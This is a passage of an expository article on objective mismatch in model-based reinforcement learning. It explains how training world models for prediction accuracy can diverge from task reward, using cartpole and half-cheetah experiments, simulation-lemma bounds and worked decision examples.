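# Objective mismatch between prediction accuracy and task reward in model-based reinforcement learning

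## How a model-based agent predicts and chooses

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. A model-based agent also learns a world model (or dynamics model), a function that predicts what comes next given the current situation and an action. The agent uses these predictions to choose its actions. Objective mismatch occurs when designers train the model for one measure, usually prediction accuracy, but use it to maximise another, reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues coined the term in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but Ross and Bagnell's *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) had already described models that fit their training data closely and still produced poor controllers.

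### The task in symbols

Cartpole is a standard toy problem. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. In a harder version, swing-up, the pole starts hanging and the agent must first swing it up. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used swing-up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, with four numbers for the state, one for the action and time steps of 0.02 seconds.

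The state $s$ is everything about the system that affects what happens next. In cartpole, this is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action $a$ is the push on the cart. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) writes the transition probability as $M(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For cartpole, $M$ is the physics of the cart and pole plus any noise. The agent does not have access to $M$, so its world model $\hat M$ estimates it.

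The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number that the agent receives at each step, say 1 while the pole is up and 0 otherwise. Adding up the rewards over an episode gives the return,

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away (two seconds of cartpole) counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's job is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

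A value function gives the return to expect from a state under a given way of acting. A pole that leans a little and is falling outward may earn the same reward this instant as a vertical one, but its value is lower because a fall is closer. For the best possible policy, the value $V(s)$ of a state and the value $Q(s,a)$ of an action in that state satisfy the Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \max_{a} Q(s,a).$$

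A world model can help an agent estimate the average over $s'$. A model-based agent can draw imagined next states from $\hat M$, whereas a model-free agent has to rely on real experience alone.

Many agents never see the state itself and work from observations such as camera images. A single frame of cartpole shows the pole's angle but not its speed, so the agent has to combine several frames. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of cartpole in which the camera is fixed and the cart can roll out of view.

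### The loop

Chua and colleagues' system, PETS, shows the usual cycle in a simple form:

1. Run one trial with random actions and record every transition $(s, a, s')$.
2. Fit the model (in PETS, five neural networks side by side) to predict $s'$ from $s$ and $a$.
3. Run another trial. At each step, search the model for a promising sequence of actions and execute only the first of them.
4. Add the new transitions to the data, refit the model and go round again.

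Model-based methods are attractive because they need less real experience. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Chua and colleagues' method needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading model-free methods.

A common alternative to step 3 is to train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on imagined episodes that the model generates. The trained policy produces an action straight away, which avoids the computation of searching at every decision. With either method, the result depends on the model's accuracy, especially on trajectories unlike those in the training data. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes this point about imagined training.

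### What "predicting well" means

The usual training objective is likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the transitions that actually occurred. Training maximises its logarithm. A typical model outputs a bell curve for each state number, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss for that number is then, up to constants,

$$\frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2.$$

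The first term penalises misses in proportion to how confident the prediction was. The second makes needlessly wide predictions costly.

If the variance is fixed at 1, the second term vanishes, leaving plain squared error. An error of 0.1 radians (nearly six degrees) in the pole's angle then adds exactly as much to the loss as an error of 0.1 metres in the cart's position, although the first is far more likely to make the pole fall. Learned variances change these weights according to how predictable each number is, not how much it matters for balancing.

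Both losses normally measure one-step error, which is the error in predicting the next state from a true state. Planning needs a rollout, a chain in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Hafner and colleagues point out that a model with perfect one-step predictions would also make perfect rollouts. But when capacity is limited, the model that predicts best one step ahead is generally not the one that predicts best over many steps.

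With images the target is much larger. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours holds 12,288 numbers, so most systems compress it into a latent state, a learned internal code, and predict in that code. Hafner and colleagues' system, PlaNet, trains its latent states by image reconstruction. It maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the frames $o_t$:

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}) \,\|\, p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\big] \Big).$$

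Here $s_t$ is the latent state. The first term measures how well a decoder rebuilds the frame from $s_t$. The second measures the distance between $q$, the distribution over the latent state that the encoder infers after seeing the frame, and $p$, the distribution the model predicted beforehand. PlaNet fixes the decoder's variance, so the reconstruction term reduces to squared error over pixels. A thin pole occupies few of those pixels, and the background fills most of the rest. The decoder serves only to shape the latent state, and the planner doesn't use the rebuilt images.

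Newer systems often drop the decoder. In next-latent prediction, an encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into a code $z_t = \phi(o_t)$, and the model predicts $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action. The loss is the distance between the predicted code and the actual one. As Zhu points out, an encoder that maps every image to the same constant makes prediction perfect but the code useless. Designers therefore add a term to the loss that keeps the codes spread out. LeWorldModel, a recent system of this type, pushes their distribution towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. This rules out the constant code but does not ensure that the codes contain the information a controller needs.

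A pure world model learns only to predict, with no reward, value or goal in its training signal. The latent models in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) are an example. They learn to predict the next latent state from data without rewards, and a planner then applies them to new tasks. PlaNet does not quite qualify because it also trains a reward predictor on the same latent states. PETS is harder to classify because its networks predict only states, but the agent gathers its data while pursuing reward, so the task still influences what the model learns.

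### Searching the model for an action

The search in step 3 usually takes the form of model-predictive control, which means planning a short way ahead, executing the first action and then planning afresh from what actually happened. The search procedure itself, the planner, is very often the cross-entropy method. PlaNet's settings give a sense of the work involved. At each decision the planner:

- starts from a bell curve for each of the next 12 actions, with mean 0 and variance 1;
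- draws 1,000 candidate action sequences from those curves;
- rolls each sequence out in the model and adds up the predicted rewards;
- keeps the 100 best sequences and refits the curves to them;
- repeats the drawing, scoring and refitting until it has done ten rounds;
- returns the mean of the curve for the first action.

The agent executes that action, adding a little noise while it gathers data, and discards the rest of the plan. After the next observation, the planner starts again from the original wide curves. Each decision therefore takes 10,000 imagined sequences, or about 120,000 single-step predictions. On cartpole, PlaNet repeats each chosen action 8 times, so a 12-action plan spans 96 simulator steps.

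Hafner and colleagues found that repeatedly narrowing the search scored higher on all six of their tasks than taking the best of 1,000 random sequences. The planner is still imperfect, so model errors don't explain all of the gap between prediction and reward. When the planner used the true simulator instead of a learned model, it scored 850 on cartpole, compared with 821 for PlaNet with its learned model and 862 for D4PG, a model-free method with far more training data. The gap was wider on a finger-spinning task, where the planner scored 825 with the true simulator and D4PG scored 985.

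An agent with a pure world model has no predicted rewards to add up, so its designers supply a planning cost, a score for the planner to minimise. For reaching a goal, the usual choice is the distance between the latent state at the end of the rollout and the latent state of a goal image:

$$\min_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+H}, z_{\text{goal}})\big].$$

For cartpole, the goal image would show the pole upright. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes pairing the cross-entropy method with latent matching as the usual practice in offline, reward-free settings. *VPFlow* (2026) counts the cross-entropy method among the standard planners for world models, though it proposes a replacement.

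### Two objectives

Lambert and colleagues set the two optimisation problems next to each other:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)}_{\text{training the model}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)}_{\text{choosing the actions}}$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model $p_\theta$ to fit $N$ recorded transitions. The planner then uses the trained model, keeping $\theta$ fixed, and adjusts the actions. The reward $r$ appears only in the planning problem.

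Two cartpole models can have the same total log-likelihood even if one makes its errors when the cart is near the end of the track and the other when the pole is almost vertical. The likelihood objective ranks them equal, but an agent that plans with the second will probably drop the pole. A reward predictor like PlaNet's reduces this mismatch somewhat because it pushes reward-relevant information into the latent state. But its loss still measures how accurately the model predicts rewards in past data, not how much reward the agent goes on to earn.

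### The inheritance from control engineering

Fitting a model first and then optimising against it is a long-established procedure in control engineering, where the first step is called system identification. Cartpole is roughly linear near the upright position, so an engineer might model it as $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is noise. The engineer would then estimate the 20 numbers in $A$ and $B$ by least squares on one-step prediction error, again without using the task reward.

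The procedure is safe under certain conditions on the data and the model. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) lists excitation and experiment design, which means disturbing the system enough to reveal how it responds. Engineers tie these conditions to identifiability, which means that only one setting of the parameters minimises the prediction error. The mismatch disappears when the fitted model is the true one. *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* (2021) writes the procedure as a two-level problem, with identification inside and control outside, and shows that under suitable consistency assumptions it reduces to optimal control of the real system.

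Lambert and colleagues name three assumptions behind this tradition: the data cover the whole space of states and actions, the supply of data is practically unlimited, and the resulting model is good enough everywhere to serve any task. A learning agent deliberately works with limited data, because the purpose of its model is to reduce the real experience it needs. Its data also fail to cover the whole space, as a side effect of learning. Once the agent begins to succeed, its trials cluster along the route to the goal, so the model learns that region well and the rest badly. A model with such gaps can hardly serve every task, as the third assumption requires.

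Returning to random data does not solve the problem. Hafner and colleagues tested a version of PlaNet that learned only from random actions, and found that cartpole and two of their other tasks required data collected by planning. On cartpole, this is probably because random pushes rarely swing the pole up, so the data contain little about balancing it.

Ross and Bagnell add a further condition, that the real system must lie within the class of models under consideration. Linear models don't meet this condition for complicated systems; Chua and colleagues found that a linear model could not capture half-cheetah well enough to control it. When the condition isn't met, the choice of controller and the quality of the model affect each other. A new policy visits states that the old data barely covered. If the model is too optimistic there, optimisation steers the agent towards those states, a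 tendency that researchers call model exploitation. Ross and Bagnell note that in practice, engineers usually go beyond the one-pass procedure by testing a controller, gathering more data where it failed and refitting the model.

### Responses to the gap

Some researchers keep the prediction loss and try to improve the model's predictions, mainly because a model that doesn't include rewards can be reused for other tasks in the same environment. Others prefer decision-aware training, in which the model's loss depends on values, rewards or the policy that will use the model. Wei and colleagues found 46 papers with solutions to the mismatch. The most common approach was to make the model affect value estimates in the same way as the environment. Researchers can also leave the model's loss unchanged and change the data the agent collects, the planner that searches the model, or the cost function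 used in planning.

A capable agent might need a world model learned independently of any goal, or it might need only the parts that affect its decisions. The model it needs can differ from the one it learns, because training for reward alone might still produce an accurate, general model of the environment, even if its designers never set out to train one. This could happen if acting well across enough tasks is impossible without such a model.

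## The 2020 experiments on likelihood and reward

Lambert and colleagues tested whether models that predict better also lead to higher reward. They used PETS, described above, to train 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of half-cheetah. For each model, they measured the log-likelihood it gave to a set of recorded transitions and the reward the PETS planner earned with it, averaged over 10 trials.

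A likelihood score depends on which transitions go into it, so they used three datasets for each task:

- Expert data come from runs with near-maximal reward, above 179 on cartpole and above 10,000 on half-cheetah. The experts were PETS planning with the true simulator and a fully trained Soft Actor-Critic agent.
- On-policy data are what PETS itself collects, taken from the end of a trial that solved the task.
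- Whole-space data cover states and actions evenly, whether or not any controller would visit them. For cartpole this is a grid of 16,807 points, or seven values for each of the four state numbers and the action. Half-cheetah has too many dimensions for a grid, so they sampled 200,000 points at random.

### How well likelihood tracked reward

The table gives the correlations that Lambert and colleagues found between likelihood and reward. A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rises in a straight line with likelihood across all the models, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

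| Data used to score likelihood | Cartpole: transitions | Cartpole: correlation | Half-cheetah: transitions | Half-cheetah: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,400 | 0.59 | 3,000 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 3,780 | 0.34 | 90,900 | 0.46 |
| Whole space | 16,807 | −0.06 | 200,000 | 0.19 |

On cartpole, the relation between likelihood and reward weakens as the evaluation data get broader. Expert transitions lie along the route that a good controller takes, so prediction errors there will lead the planner to choose actions that reduce reward. Most grid points lie in states that a competent controller never reaches, so errors there don't reduce reward. The grid also overlaps little with the data that PETS gathered and trained on, so likelihood on the grid largely measures how each network extrapolates.

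Lambert and colleagues describe this fading as the general trend, but half-cheetah doesn't follow it. Its correlation is close to zero (0.07) on expert data and highest on on-policy data. The half-cheetah models form two clusters on the expert data, which Lambert and colleagues link to a failure in early trials from which the agent cannot recover. A single correlation coefficient summarizes two clusters poorly, so the 0.07 may not mean much. On both tasks, the correlation is weak on whole-space data and moderate on on-policy data, which is the data a designer normally has. Squaring the on-policy correlations shows that a straight-line fit to likelihood accounts for about 12% of the variation in reward on cartpole and 21% on half-cheetah.

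The paper compares these numbers with a perfect correlation, which it says should appear if the assumptions behind model-based reinforcement learning were fully valid. That standard is too demanding because cartpole reward tops out at about 180, so once a model is good enough to balance the pole, further gains in likelihood cannot raise reward. This ceiling lowers the correlation even if every earlier improvement in prediction helped. Pooling models from early and late trials probably biases the correlation upward, because models trained on more data tend to be better at both prediction and control. The pooled models can therefore show a correlation even if likelihood barely predicts reward among models trained on equal amounts of data.

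The correlation between likelihood and reward also depends on how likelihood is computed. By default, PETS shuffles the validation transitions into random batches, where one outlier can dominate a batch's loss, but the planner compares whole trajectories. When Lambert and colleagues computed likelihood on unbroken stretches of trajectory instead, the half-cheetah correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.63 (the main results give 0.46 rather than 0.49 for the same plot). Larger random batches alone raised it to 0.54, so about a third of the gain came from batch size. On cartpole, the correlation rose only from 0.34 to 0.36. Part of the weak relation on half-cheetah therefore came from a poor measure of prediction, though even a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation in reward unexplained.

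### Training past the best controller

In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained models on the cartpole grid data and ran the controller with each model after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They trained 50 models of each of four types, which were single networks and ensembles that predicted either a bell curve or a single value.

The networks that predicted bell curves reached the highest rewards, but their rewards then fell even though their validation loss was still slowly improving at epoch 500. Keeping the network with the lowest validation loss, as is usual, would have meant discarding a better controller from earlier in training. The networks that predicted single values never reached full performance.

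In the same runs, the model's error for on-policy data started to rise before the reward fell. Lambert and colleagues call this encouraging because it suggests that designers could prevent the mismatch on simple tasks. One way would be to test the model on states the controller visits and stop training when the error there starts to rise. The team didn't repeat the experiment on half-cheetah, where PETS trains its models incrementally on a growing dataset.

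In the ordinary PETS loop, cartpole reward also levelled off well before likelihood did. This is harmless, since the later data only improve predictions that the task doesn't depend on. But when the researchers added up to 20,000 irrelevant transitions from short random runs to the cartpole training set, the agent learned the task more slowly with the larger additions. They attribute the slowdown to the network using some of its capacity to fit these transitions.

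Concentrating a model on one task can make it less useful when the task changes. With the same cartpole models, reward dropped as the cart's goal position moved away from the centre, by up to 1 unit in either direction. This happened because the cart was close to the centre in nearly all the training data collected over 20 trials.

### Ruining the controller while keeping the likelihood

The third experiment was an adversarial attack, meaning a deliberate search for a small change that makes a network fail. Lambert and colleagues proceeded as follows:

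1. They took one bell-curve network from the last trial of a PETS run on cartpole. It earned a reward of 176 and had a log-likelihood of 4.827 on its on-policy validation data.
2. They froze all of the network except its last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters.
3. They searched for new values for that layer with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tests a population of candidates and shifts the population towards the best ones. It needs no gradients, which suits this problem because the total reward is not differentiable.
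4. They scored a candidate as better the less reward the planner earned with it, but imposed a large penalty if the validation likelihood dropped.

The resulting model's reward over five trials was only 98, a drop of 44%, although its likelihood was slightly higher than before. Along an expert trajectory, the actions planned with the two models look much the same except for a peak at step 25, so a brief difference in actions was enough to ruin the trial.

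The attack shows that a model can predict recorded data as well as a good model does and still produce a bad controller. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the parameter settings with low model loss occupy a larger space than those that also earn high reward. But the attack can't show how often ordinary likelihood training produces such bad models. CMA-ES searched specifically for low reward, so it could have found one even if they are rare.

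The claim that the altered model was "equally good at prediction" rests on validation data from the original, successful controller. The penalty protected the model's accuracy only on those transitions. A controller that begins to fail soon enters other states, where the altered model may well predict much worse. This would make the result less paradoxical, but it would not help a designer who has only the validation loss.

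A smaller comparison is more informative about ordinary training because it used models that nobody had altered. Lambert and colleagues picked out half-cheetah models with similar likelihoods but extremely different rewards, so ordinary training sometimes produces them. The researchers chose these models for their contrast, however, and did not report how common such models are. They also plotted the actions that the planner chose with each model and found no clear reason for the difference in reward.

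### Weighting the data by distance from the best route

As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues kept the prediction loss but made some transitions count for more. They multiplied the loss $l(\hat y, y)$ on each transition by a weight that shrinks with distance from the optimal trajectory:

$$\omega(y) = c\,e^{-d^*(y)}, \qquad \text{new loss} = l(\hat y, y)\cdot \omega(y).$$

Here $d^*(y)$ is the distance from the transition to the nearest point on an expert's path through the space of states and actions, and $c$ is a constant. This focuses the model's capacity on the region the task requires, while nearby transitions still have some influence on training.

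To test this on cartpole, they sampled 25 million transitions uniformly and measured how far each lay from the 200 points of an expert trajectory. From these they built training sets of between 10 and 2,500 transitions, with distance limits ranging from very tight to almost none. Weighting raised the reward on the smaller datasets, but results varied more on the larger ones. Training only on transitions very close to the expert path made the controller worse. The planner samples its actions partly at random, so the cart strays from the path, and the model has to predict what happens there.

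The method's weights require the optimal trajectory, but the purpose of learning the model is to find a good trajectory. Lambert and colleagues accept that this makes the method impractical when the optimal trajectory is unknown, and they suggest alternating between estimating the trajectory and the weights as the agent learns. They also considered weighting each transition by its reward, which is always available, but argued against it because, in swing-up, such weights would favour states where the pole is already upright and neglect the swing that gets it there.

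### Earlier results and the history of the name

Both tasks in the 2020 paper are small simulations, and all the models come from one algorithm. Lambert and colleagues ask for tests with other algorithms, and researchers did not look for the mismatch in models that predict latent states until later. However, a 2013 paper had already provided evidence from a physical system. *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues) studied the case from Ross and Bagnell in which no available model matches the real system.

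In one test, Joseph and colleagues used a version of cartpole in which the pole starts upright and a downward wind pushes on it. Their model left out the wind and had three adjustable parameters (the two masses and the pole's length). They compared fitting these parameters by maximum likelihood with their own method, which searches for the values that lead to the most reward. It changes one parameter slightly, finds the best policy for the changed model, estimates that policy's return from recorded data and keeps the change if the estimate improves.

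With no wind, the two methods scored about the same, 449 for maximum likelihood and 457 for the reward-based search. At a wind force of 0.3, maximum likelihood fell to 43, while the reward-based search scored 385, not far below the 413 achieved with the true model. More training data did not help maximum likelihood. At a force of 0.2, it scored 171 with both 50 and 20,000 episodes.

The physical test used a flat plate hinged in a channel of flowing water, which tends to swing the plate round to point downstream. The controller had to keep the plate pointing upstream by moving the hinge. Joseph and colleagues fitted the same simple cartpole model to about 45 minutes of recorded data, once by maximum likelihood and once by reward. The maximum-likelihood version kept the plate in position for less than a second on average, while the reward-based version lasted the full ten seconds in all ten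 trials. This effect is larger than any in the 2020 correlations, but the model had three parameters and could not describe moving water. The 2020 experiments added evidence that the problem also occurs with neural networks, which are far more flexible.

Joseph and colleagues also found an extreme case of irrelevant data causing harm. In mountain car, a toy task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, they added a second valley with different dynamics that a good policy never enters. Maximum likelihood fitted one set of parameters to both valleys, and the resulting policy never reached the goal. When they removed the second valley's data, and the model could represent the rest of the task exactly, maximum likelihood did as well as the true model.

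Other researchers also worked on the problem before it had its present name. The organisers of the NeurIPS workshop *From Bad Models to Good Policies (Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty)* asked how misspecified models could yield good policies. In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) called minimising a probabilistic loss "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem, and proposed a loss that takes the value function into account.

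The 2020 paper gave this scattered work a common name, "objective mismatch". Wei and colleagues surveyed the field by searching for that phrase and then following the paper's references and citations, which led them to older studies that had never used the term. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applied the term to training language models from human feedback, where a higher score from a learned model of human preferences does not guarantee better results in other evaluations.

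On model-based reinforcement learning itself, the survey makes more cautious claims than the 2020 paper, although Lambert and Calandra worked on both. Wei and colleagues call the relationship between model learning and policy optimisation "highly nuanced". They cite later work in which extra model accuracy improved the policy's performance less and less. They also note a theoretical argument that learning from one-step transitions is optimal if the agent tracks its uncertainty about the model, which is generally intractable to do exactly.

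## What prediction error can and cannot guarantee about reward

The simulation lemma provides a theoretical justification for likelihood training. It bounds the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) stated a later version that also covers policies unlike the one that gathered the data. Wei and colleagues cite this version as the reason for training on likelihood.

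### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures model error by the KL divergence between the true dynamics $M$ and the model $\hat M$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, \hat M) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M}\big[\log M(s' \mid s,a) - \log \hat M(s' \mid s,a)\big].$$

The KL divergence between the true dynamics and the model is the average amount by which the model's log-likelihood falls below that of the true dynamics. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The true dynamics stay fixed during training, so any gain in the model's expected log-likelihood lowers the divergence by the same amount.

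Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that gathered the data and $\pi$ the policy under evaluation. Suppose that the model's divergence, averaged over the states and actions that $\pi_b$ visits, is at most $\epsilon_M$. Suppose also that the divergence between the two policies is at most $\epsilon_\pi$ in every state, and that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Writing $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return in the real environment and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ for the return in the model, the lemma as Wei and colleagues quote it is

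$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}_{\text{model term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}}_{\text{policy term}}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Per-step error. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with divergence $\epsilon$ disagree about at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ of the probability. At each step, therefore, the model sends at most that share of its imagined episodes to the wrong place.
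2. Accumulation. An episode that has gone astray may stay astray, so these shares add up over time. With later steps discounted, the share of time spent in the wrong states can reach $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\epsilon_M/2}$. The return is the average reward over that time multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a wrong state can change the reward by $2R_{\max}$. Multiplying these together gives the model term, in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice.
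3. Leaving the data. The first two steps cover only $\pi_b$, because $\epsilon_M$ is an average over the states that $\pi_b$ visits. To reach $\pi$, the proof compares the two policies once in the real environment and once in the model. Differences between policies accumulate in the same way as model errors, and the two comparisons together give the policy term.

The original lemma had no policy term, but it required the model to be accurate for every state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out both versions. A designer can estimate only the average error over the data from recorded transitions. The survey notes that errors in a learned reward function are less serious than errors in the dynamics. Reward errors don't accumulate from step to step, so the bound multiplies them by only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

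### Working the numbers

Take a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a model error of 0.0001. This is a very accurate model. If it predicts bell curves of the right width, an error of 0.0001 means that their centres are off by about 1.4% of a standard deviation. The model term is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.99 \times 1}{0.01^2} \times \sqrt{0.0001} \approx 140.$$

No return can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the bound rules nothing out, even for the policy that gathered the data. A model that is perfect everywhere gives the correct return for every policy and is safe to plan with, but a very good model may carry no guarantee. The bound is this loose largely because the horizon is long. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same model error would give a bound of about 1.3, while returns could reach 10.

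Part of the 140 is slack in the proof. The lemma allows for rewards as low as −1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from each of them leaves every comparison unchanged and halves $R_{\max}$, which brings the bound down to 70. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found a further source of slack in the accumulation step. The older argument lets the model misplace another 0.71% of the probability at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced 141%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that is still in the right place, which shrinks by at most 0.71% of itself per step. If $\delta$ is the share misplaced per step, and the reward function is exact, their bound is

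$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

or about 41 out of 100 here. It requires the model error to be at most 0.0001 in every state, not just on average.

KL divergence permits a still better bound for the data-gathering policy, because the divergences at successive steps of an episode simply add up. Adding them first, and converting the total to a share of probability only at the end, gives

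$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_M}{2(1-\gamma)}}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. That is about 7 points out of 100 when the error is 0.0001. But at an error of 0.02, with the centres of the bell curves off by a fifth of a standard deviation, the bound is back to about 100. How good a model must be before it carries a guarantee therefore depends partly on the proof, but the requirement is strict in all of them.

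The policy term is harder to reduce. A divergence of 0.0001 between the new and old policies adds twice as much to the lemma's bound as a model error of the same size. Wei and colleagues point out that keeping the policies close conflicts with the usual aim of improving quickly on the old one. Keeping them close also requires knowing how the old policy acts in every state, which is difficult when that policy keeps changing or when someone else collected the data.

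An agent also needs accurate returns for more than one policy, because it compares many policies and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's true return falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the bound on the error in a single policy's return, since the model may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the chosen one's.

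### A choice between two actions

A bound describes the worst case and doesn't show which of two imperfect models an agent should use. The model with the lower prediction error can be the wrong one to use, even for a single decision. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky action is better because its average reward is 1.2. Two models have the correct rewards but different estimates of the probability.

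| | Probability that the risky action pays | Its average payoff | Action chosen | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.60 | 1.20 | Risky | 0 |
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.90 | Safe | 0.045 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 1.90 | Risky | 0.56 |

Model B's divergence is about 12 times Model A's, so A will score better on any test of likelihood with enough data. Yet the agent earns 0.2 more per choice with B. The decision depends only on whether the estimate is above 0.5, and that threshold has no special weight in the likelihood.

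B is not a better model in general. If the safe action gave a reward of 1.5, an agent using A would correctly choose it, but an agent using B would still gamble and lose 0.3 on average. B does well in the original example because its large error happens to overestimate the better action's reward.

Small errors do guarantee a good decision when the actions differ enough in value. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that choose between computer programs before running them, proves that if the estimated value of every option is off by at most $\epsilon$, the agent picks the best option whenever that option's value exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2\epsilon$. In the example the gap is 0.2, so value errors below 0.1 would guarantee the right choice, but Model A's error is 0.3. The closer the actions are in value, the more accurate the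 model must be to guarantee the best choice, but the less reward a mistake loses.

### How prediction and reward come apart

At least five mechanisms can make prediction error a poor guide to reward, and they call for different repairs.

Some prediction errors are in variables irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a camera image. These errors do not themselves change the agent's decisions, but they raise the total error and so make it unreliable for comparing models.

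Irrelevant variables become harmful when a model has too little capacity to fit everything. Lee and colleagues construct a case with exact numbers. One option pays with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3. Each outcome also includes ten irrelevant yes-or-no signals, which come up "yes" with probability 0.1 for the better option and 0.9 for the worse one. The model has just one number per option, which has to serve as the probability of the payoff and of all ten signals. Likelihood training sets that number to the average:

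$$\frac{0.8 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.16, \qquad \frac{0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{11} \approx 0.85.$$

An agent that uses this model picks the worse option every time and loses 0.5 on average. More data won't help, because the model's values are the ones that unlimited data would produce. A model with a separate number for the payoff would choose correctly under the same likelihood loss. The failure also depends on the signals being more common for the worse option. If they were equally common for both, the averages would rank the two options correctly.

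Rare events can determine whether an agent succeeds at a task while contributing almost nothing to the average error. If picking up a key accounts for one transition in 1,000 and the model gets it completely wrong, with a squared error of 1, that error adds only 0.001 to the mean. Collecting more examples of the event may be enough to fix this.

Errors also compound over rollouts, as in the lemma's accumulation step, though replanning after every action limits the damage. Xu and colleagues propose adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the model's transitions from real ones and the model is trained to make them indistinguishable. The model term in the bound then grows linearly with $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of quadratically, so an error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 2.8 instead of 141. (The figure is 141 rather than 140 because their statement of the one-step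 lemma omits the factor $\gamma$.) The two bounds are not directly comparable, because the new method's error is measured over whole episodes, in which one-step mistakes have already accumulated, so 0.0001 is harder to achieve. Still, when Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 20 recorded trajectories, the adversarial models predicted the return of the data-gathering policy more accurately in all three environments they tested.

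The fifth mechanism is using the model outside its data, which the policy term covers. A planner searches for plans with high scores, and those scores include the model's errors. Suppose about 900 candidate plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest score will then be too high by 3.2 standard deviations on average, based on Lee and colleagues' calculation of the maximum of 907 such draws. This would be harmless if all plans were equally good and the errors equally large, but errors tend to be larger where data are scarce, which leads to model exploitation. Designers can counter it by gathering new data or penalising plans with uncertain predictions.

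### Equal error in different places

Lambert and colleagues could not separate these mechanisms in their experiments because their neural networks differed in many ways at once. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated the effect of irrelevant variables by building models in which they could control where the errors occurred.

The environment is an 8 by 8 grid divided by a wall with a single door. An agent and a key start at random positions on the western side. The agent has 60 steps to pick up the key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side. An optimal policy takes 11 to 13 steps. The state consists of 12 numbers. Six are relevant to the task: the two coordinates of the agent, the two coordinates of the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six have no effect on the task. They are a colour that stays fixed during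 an episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving distractors.

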